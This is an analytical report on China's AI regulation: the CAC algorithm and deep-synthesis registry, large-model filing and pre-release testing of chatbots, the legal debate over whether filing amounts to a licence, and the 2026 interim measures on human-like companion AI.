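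In November 2026, Apple added a compliance page to App Store Connect where developers submit filing details for apps distributed in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). The page covers chatbots, image and video generation, and voice or face editing. Developers who use another company's technology may also have to upload an authorisation or usage agreement, and the page accepts security assessment reports. Developers must provide the information when they submit a new app, and have until 31 January 2027 to provide it for existing apps.

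### How many entries

The CAC has published deep synthesis filings in batches since June 2023. The seventh batch, in August 2024, listed 487 algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. By November 2025, the CAC had published its fourteenth batch.

For Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analyst combined the CAC's records in one spreadsheet to see where, in which sectors and how fast companies were building generative AI. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* reports a total of 3,739 tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, with 250 to 300 more each month. At that pace the total would have passed 8,000 by autumn 2026. WIRED's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* mentions tools for managing homestays, drafting patents and running power grids.

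The CAC's own running total is much smaller because it covers only the large-model filing, the stricter procedure for public generative AI services. The latest figures are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | First batch in the algorithm registry | 30 |
| August 2024 | Seventh batch of deep synthesis algorithms | 487 |
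| April 2025 | All generative AI tools in the algorithm registry | 3,739 |
| 31 October 2026 | Services that had completed large-model filing | 1,245 |
| 31 October 2026 | Apps and functions registered locally because they use an already filed model | 955 |

The same announcement requires apps already on the market to display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, much as Article 26 did for recommendation services.

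Later rules have also added to what companies file. Since September 2025, the Labelling Measures have required providers to include material about their labels in their filings. The services that completed large-model filing in September and October 2026 included three that run on mobile phones and one for "anthropomorphic interaction", in which a chatbot imitates a person. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) records that separate rules on such chatbots took effect in July 2026.

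On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single website for filings on generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain. Its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) announced that the old algorithm and blockchain systems would close the same day. Article 24 names the old algorithm system, but its filing procedure continues on the new website.

### Does the registry make new rules easier to write?

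Sheehan argued in 2023 that the registry works as "regulatory scaffolding". Once officials have a standard disclosure form, any ministry can require it in a new rule and adjust the questions. Officials also learn from each round of filings and from meetings with the companies which questions they should have asked.

The speed of the generative AI rules fits this argument. In December 2020, the party's Central Committee called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC and its partners issued the 2021 Provisions nearly 13 months after that call and signed the Deep Synthesis Provisions almost two years after it. By contrast, the CAC published draft generative AI rules only about four and a half months after ChatGPT's release, and the final Interim Measures followed three months later. A different CAC bureau appears to have drafted the measures, and it could cite the registry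 without having designed it.

But the registry can explain only a small part of that speed. ChatGPT created an urgency that recommendation algorithms never had, and the draft covered almost the same applications as the Deep Synthesis Provisions, so officials could reuse much more than the filing clause. The hardest arguments in 2023 were about the accuracy of training data and output, which a filing form did not help resolve. The existing registry helped modestly by saving the drafters the work of writing a filing procedure and building a website for it.

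There is less evidence that filing taught officials much about the technology. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that CAC officials at one meeting showed so little grasp of the technical details that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan regards such meetings as awkward but probably necessary, and the CAC did later adapt the registry for technical supporters. However, Bit Wise calls algorithm filing "largely a formality", and instead of relying on it when chatbots arrived, the authorities added the large-model filing, in which they test the models themselves.

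The registry has value despite its thin public entries. They are almost no help to a Weibo user who wants to know why a topic is trending, but officials can see more than the user can, and even the public part works as a census of the industry, as Trivium China's spreadsheet demonstrates. Sheehan and Du argue similarly that the early registry gave officials a rough outline of the country's influential algorithms and showed them where to ask for more information.

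Sheehan also expected the separate rules to lead to a "capstone" national AI law. He pointed to internet regulation as a precedent, where ministries issued narrow rules for years before the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 drew on them. In June 2023 the State Council had announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law that year. Sheehan thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024 and that revision would take another six to eighteen months. On that timetable, the legislature would have had a finished text by about mid-2026.

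In early November 2026, China still had no dedicated national AI law. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) had reported in July that China intended to accelerate AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported much the same on 4 November, after a press conference by the state planning commission, and noted that there was still no such law. Two days later, the legislature's standing committee ended a session at which it ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, but the list of new laws in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not include one on AI.

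Sheehan expected a national law too soon, though he may still be right that China is moving toward one. The filing system could even be part of the reason for the delay, because the CAC has less need of a national law as long as it can bring each new kind of service into the system with a departmental rule.

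## Security assessment: from self-assessment to approval before release

Chinese rules on algorithms use the term "security assessment" (安全评估) for several different duties, which English summaries often conflate. The table lists four of them. The first three come from the 2021 Provisions, as translated by Toner and colleagues, and the last comes from the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

| Duty | Who assesses | When it applies | Who receives the result |
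|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm self-assessment report, 2021 Provisions, Art. 24 | The provider | Services that meet the public-opinion trigger, within 10 working days of launch | The CAC, as part of the filing |
| Security assessment, 2021 Provisions, Art. 27 | The provider or a firm it hires | Services that meet the trigger, at launch and after certain changes | The local internet regulator and the police |
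| Official assessment, 2021 Provisions, Art. 28 | The CAC with other agencies | Any recommendation service | The provider, with a deadline for fixing problems |
| Assessment of sensitive tools, Deep Synthesis Provisions, Art. 15 | The provider, the technical supporter or a firm they hire | Tools for faces, voices and certain other content | Not stated |

The operator of a large news app must therefore produce two reports, one on its algorithm and one on its service as a whole. Of the two, the 2021 Provisions set a fine only for omitting the algorithm report.

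Article 28 sets no conditions for when officials may assess a service, so they may assess even one that never had to file. Article 29 requires them to keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

Article 15 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires a security assessment based on what a tool can do, regardless of how many people use it. As Sheehan summarises it, the duty covers tools that edit biometric features or produce content that might involve national security or "the nation's image". A company that supplies voice-cloning software to a dozen businesses must therefore assess it, even though the software alone is unlikely to sway public opinion. Article 20 repeats the general duty for new products that do meet the public-opinion trigger.

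### The 2018 rules behind Article 27

Article 27, a single sentence, requires providers to conduct an assessment under "relevant State provisions". These are mainly the CAC's 2018 rules, which took effect on 30 November that year. Creemers (2018) translated them into English in *Translation: New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China*.

Unlike the 2021 Provisions, the 2018 rules specify which services they cover. Article 2 lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could incite people to "engage in specific activities". Under this definition, an app for parenting tips probably counts if its users can post or chat.

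Five events require an assessment:

- the launch of such a service, or the addition of such a function
- new technology that greatly changes the service's influence on opinion or its capacity to mobilise people
- a marked rise in users with the same effect
- the spread of illegal or harmful information that existing safeguards failed to stop
- a written demand from the internet regulator or the police

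The company must submit its report before the launch or the change in the first two cases, and within 30 working days in the other three.

The report has to cover the company's security staff, its checks on users' real identities, the logs it keeps, its handling of harmful posts and group names, its protection of personal data and its complaints system. It must also explain how the company will help the internet regulator, the police and the state security agencies. In 2018 the CAC was mainly concerned with what users might say to each other, and it did not require companies to explain how an algorithm ranks posts or what data trained it.

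The company sends the report through a national online platform to the internet regulator and the police at city level or higher. Officials review the written report, and they can order a new assessment if it is deficient or inspect the company on site. The company must report before launch but does not need approval, because the rules set no deadline for the review and do not tell the company to wait for it. If a company refuses to do the assessment, Article 13 directs officials to announce on the platform that the service carries security risks, and then to supervise and inspect it.

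The CAC had used a stricter model a year earlier, for online news only. Under the *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (DigiChina, 2017), a news service had to assess a new technology before using it and then ask the authorities to conduct their own assessment within 45 working days. If the authorities found risks that the service's safeguards did not cover, the service could not use the technology until it had fixed them. News services already needed a permit, and a company that refused to comply could eventually lose its permit.

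The 2021 Provisions therefore contributed less to security assessment than to filing. They introduced the self-assessment report on the algorithm and an explicit power for officials to assess recommendation services, although the 2018 rules already allowed inspections. The general duty in Article 27 came from the 2018 rules, including its trigger, contents and recipients. When later rules repeat the phrase "relevant State provisions", they refer to those 2018 rules rather than to the 2021 Provisions.

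### What the drafters of 2023 took out

Article 6 of the April 2023 draft on generative AI was more direct. It cited the 2018 rules by name and required providers to submit a security assessment to the national CAC before offering a product to the public. It did not mention the public-opinion trigger, so a narrow writing tool would have needed an assessment just as a general chatbot would.

Article 17 of the final Interim Measures restored the trigger, went back to citing "relevant State provisions", and dropped the words requiring submission before launch. On paper this was a clear concession to industry, but a limited one, because the 2018 rules still required a report before launch.

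In practice, the CAC's requirements became stricter than those in its own draft. Bit Wise reports that in the summer of 2023 some lawyers were talking about "security assessment 2.0". After the final Measures came out, they settled on the name "large-model filing" instead. The vague wording of Article 17 probably made this tightening easier, since it let the CAC change what an assessment involved without amending the Measures.

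### A public chatbot goes through the procedure

The best account of the large-model filing comes from interviews Bit Wise conducted between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through it. The lawyers warned that the procedure was poorly formalised and kept changing.

Suppose that a company in Shanghai had built its own model and wanted to offer it to the public as a chatbot at that time. It would normally begin with the algorithm filing. For many products that was the end of the matter, but a chatbot open to the public also needed the large-model filing. The company would prepare a set of annexes, including:

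- a security self-assessment report
- the service agreement for users
- the rules its staff followed when labelling training data
- its list of blocked keywords
- the questions it used to test the model

The company would then create test accounts for the Shanghai office of the CAC, so that officials could question its chatbot before release. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing to organisations they could not identify. No official document explained what the testers asked. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the content of the answers mattered most.

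If the testers disliked the answers, the company fine-tuned the model and tried again, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer pointed out that a company could not really fail, because it could always adjust the model and resubmit. But it could spend a long time repeating this process. Once the CAC was satisfied, the provincial office published the filing, and the national CAC later added it to a combined list. Officials apparently stayed in touch with the company after launch.

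Interviewees disagreed about whether a company applied for the large-model filing itself or waited for the CAC to ask. Some said that provincial offices ran their own tests, and others that they only forwarded documents to Beijing. Officials seem to have read "public" broadly, since they put some products meant only for businesses through the procedure.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so it is hard to judge how difficult the filing is to complete. The news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, and about 45% had completed the filing. But research institutions had built 60 of them and may never have planned a public release.

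According to one lawyer, the CAC was by then struggling with the volume and considering full tests only for high-risk models. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the large-model filing and lower its cost to companies. Part of that relief has probably come through a separate local procedure called registration (登记), for apps that only call a model someone else has filed. The Shanghai company could use this procedure if it launched today with Baidu's model. It would still need the full filing if it used its own model, now with the 2025 standard as a guide to the tests.

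Completed large-model filings rose from 190 in August 2024 to 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China reported a total of 1,245 in October 2026, or about 50 new filings a month over ten months, compared with 37 a month in 2025. Local registration is growing faster, with the number of registered apps more than doubling from 435 over the same period.

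According to the CAC's announcement, the Interim Measures require this work, but Article 17 mentions only the security assessment and the algorithm filing under the 2021 Provisions. The large-model filing is better understood as a new version of the security assessment, which fits its early nickname and its first annex. It is clearly not the algorithm filing, which companies complete separately. In substance, it is much closer to the 2017 rules on news services than to anything in the 2021 Provisions.

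### Registration or licence?

Researchers have described the system in opposite ways. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and no longer needed a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise, who quotes both, concludes that an easy algorithm filing and a demanding large-model filing run in parallel.

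This explains much of the disagreement. Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing and the local registration of apps that use a filed model. For a company with its own new chatbot, Sheehan's is closer to the truth. Officials test the product before the public can use it, and can keep it off the market until they are satisfied with its answers. The evidence for this comes from a small number of interviews, but the interviewees agree on the central point.

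App stores referred to permits even earlier. 解 and colleagues report that the operator that removed ChatGPT apps in July 2023 told their developers that they lacked a permit required to operate in China and mentioned the industry ministry. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require filing and assessment but create no permit. The operator may have meant the ministry's long-standing licence for commercial websites.

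Whether a filing may work as a permit is also a legal question. China's Administrative Licensing Law, in force since 2004, defines a permit as an agency's consent to a particular activity after an application and review. Normally only laws and State Council regulations can create one, though local authorities have some narrower powers to do so. Under Article 16, a departmental rule may specify how to administer a permit established by higher law, but it may not create a new one. It seems the Interim Measures were drafted with this limit in mind. Under their Article 23, providers must obtain a permit where "laws or administrative regulations" require one, but the article does not itself create a permit.

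Chinese scholars disagree about the legal nature of algorithm filings. Liu Tianlong (刘田龙, 2025) argues in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that the dispute has held back the filing system. He proposes treating a filing as an "administrative factual act", roughly an official action that has practical effects but does not itself grant or remove legal rights. On this view, the CAC records that an algorithm exists but does not authorise it. Liu also wants clearer limits on what companies must submit and better rules on what the CAC discloses.

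That description fits algorithm filing well as the 2021 Provisions set it out, but it does not fit large-model filing, where a company cannot in practice launch until officials accept its model. Under the Licensing Law's definition, large-model filing looks very much like a permit, which a departmental rule cannot create.

The label matters to companies because an agency that refuses a permit must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal, but a company on its fourth round of fine-tuning has not received a refusal it could appeal. The State Council could close this gap by putting the procedure into an administrative regulation. One of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed expected something similar: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

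### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other bodies issued interim measures on AI services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The measures, which took effect on 15 July, cover virtual companions and emotional support, and exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that involve no such relationship. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

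The text includes all three tools from 2021, but the value requirement has become narrower and firmer. Article 8 forbids providers to generate content that violates the Core Socialist Values, and Article 11 requires training data to conform to them, but the text imposes no general duty to uphold them. The technical standards had already interpreted the older clauses in much the same way.

The same article forbids excessive flattery that draws users into emotional dependence, which goes further than the ban on addictive algorithms in Article 8 of the 2021 Provisions. It also bars content that might lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour. Article 18 of the 2021 Provisions uses nearly the same words, though the wording dates back to the 2019 rules on online content.

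Article 26 cites the 2021 Provisions by name for filing, as the 2022 and 2023 rules did, and adds an annual check of the filed materials. The article does not repeat the public-opinion trigger, so it could apply to every provider. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets it as covering only providers that must already file under the 2021 Provisions.

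The security assessment has changed most. The CAC's draft of December 2025 still referred providers to "relevant State provisions", but the final Article 22 replaces that phrase with the full duty. Providers must assess a service when they launch it or add related functions, when new technology changes it greatly, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (the 2018 rules referred only to a marked rise in users). They must also assess it when a risk to national security or the public interest appears, or when officials demand it.

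Latham & Watkins reads Article 22 as requiring the assessment before launch. The article does not expressly say so, but the advice is sensible because Article 25 requires app stores to check the assessment and filing of every such app.

The report goes to the provincial internet regulator, which shares it with other agencies. The report must cover the training data, how the service recognises users in crisis and intervenes, users' ages and how long they use the service, and how it protects children and the elderly. Real-name checks and help for the police, both prominent in 2018, are not on the list. Further detail will probably come from technical standards, as it did for chatbots. Xinhua quotes Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, calling for supporting standards.

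Provincial officials review the reports every year and may inspect a provider that has skipped its assessment. Article 30 adds the penalty that the 2021 Provisions lacked. If no higher law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan and ordered to stop the service. If the violation has harmed someone's life or health, the fine can reach 200,000 yuan.

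None of these articles requires a provider to wait for officials to approve its assessment. But the new measures supplement the older rules, so a company that builds its own model for a virtual companion must still complete the large-model filing before release.
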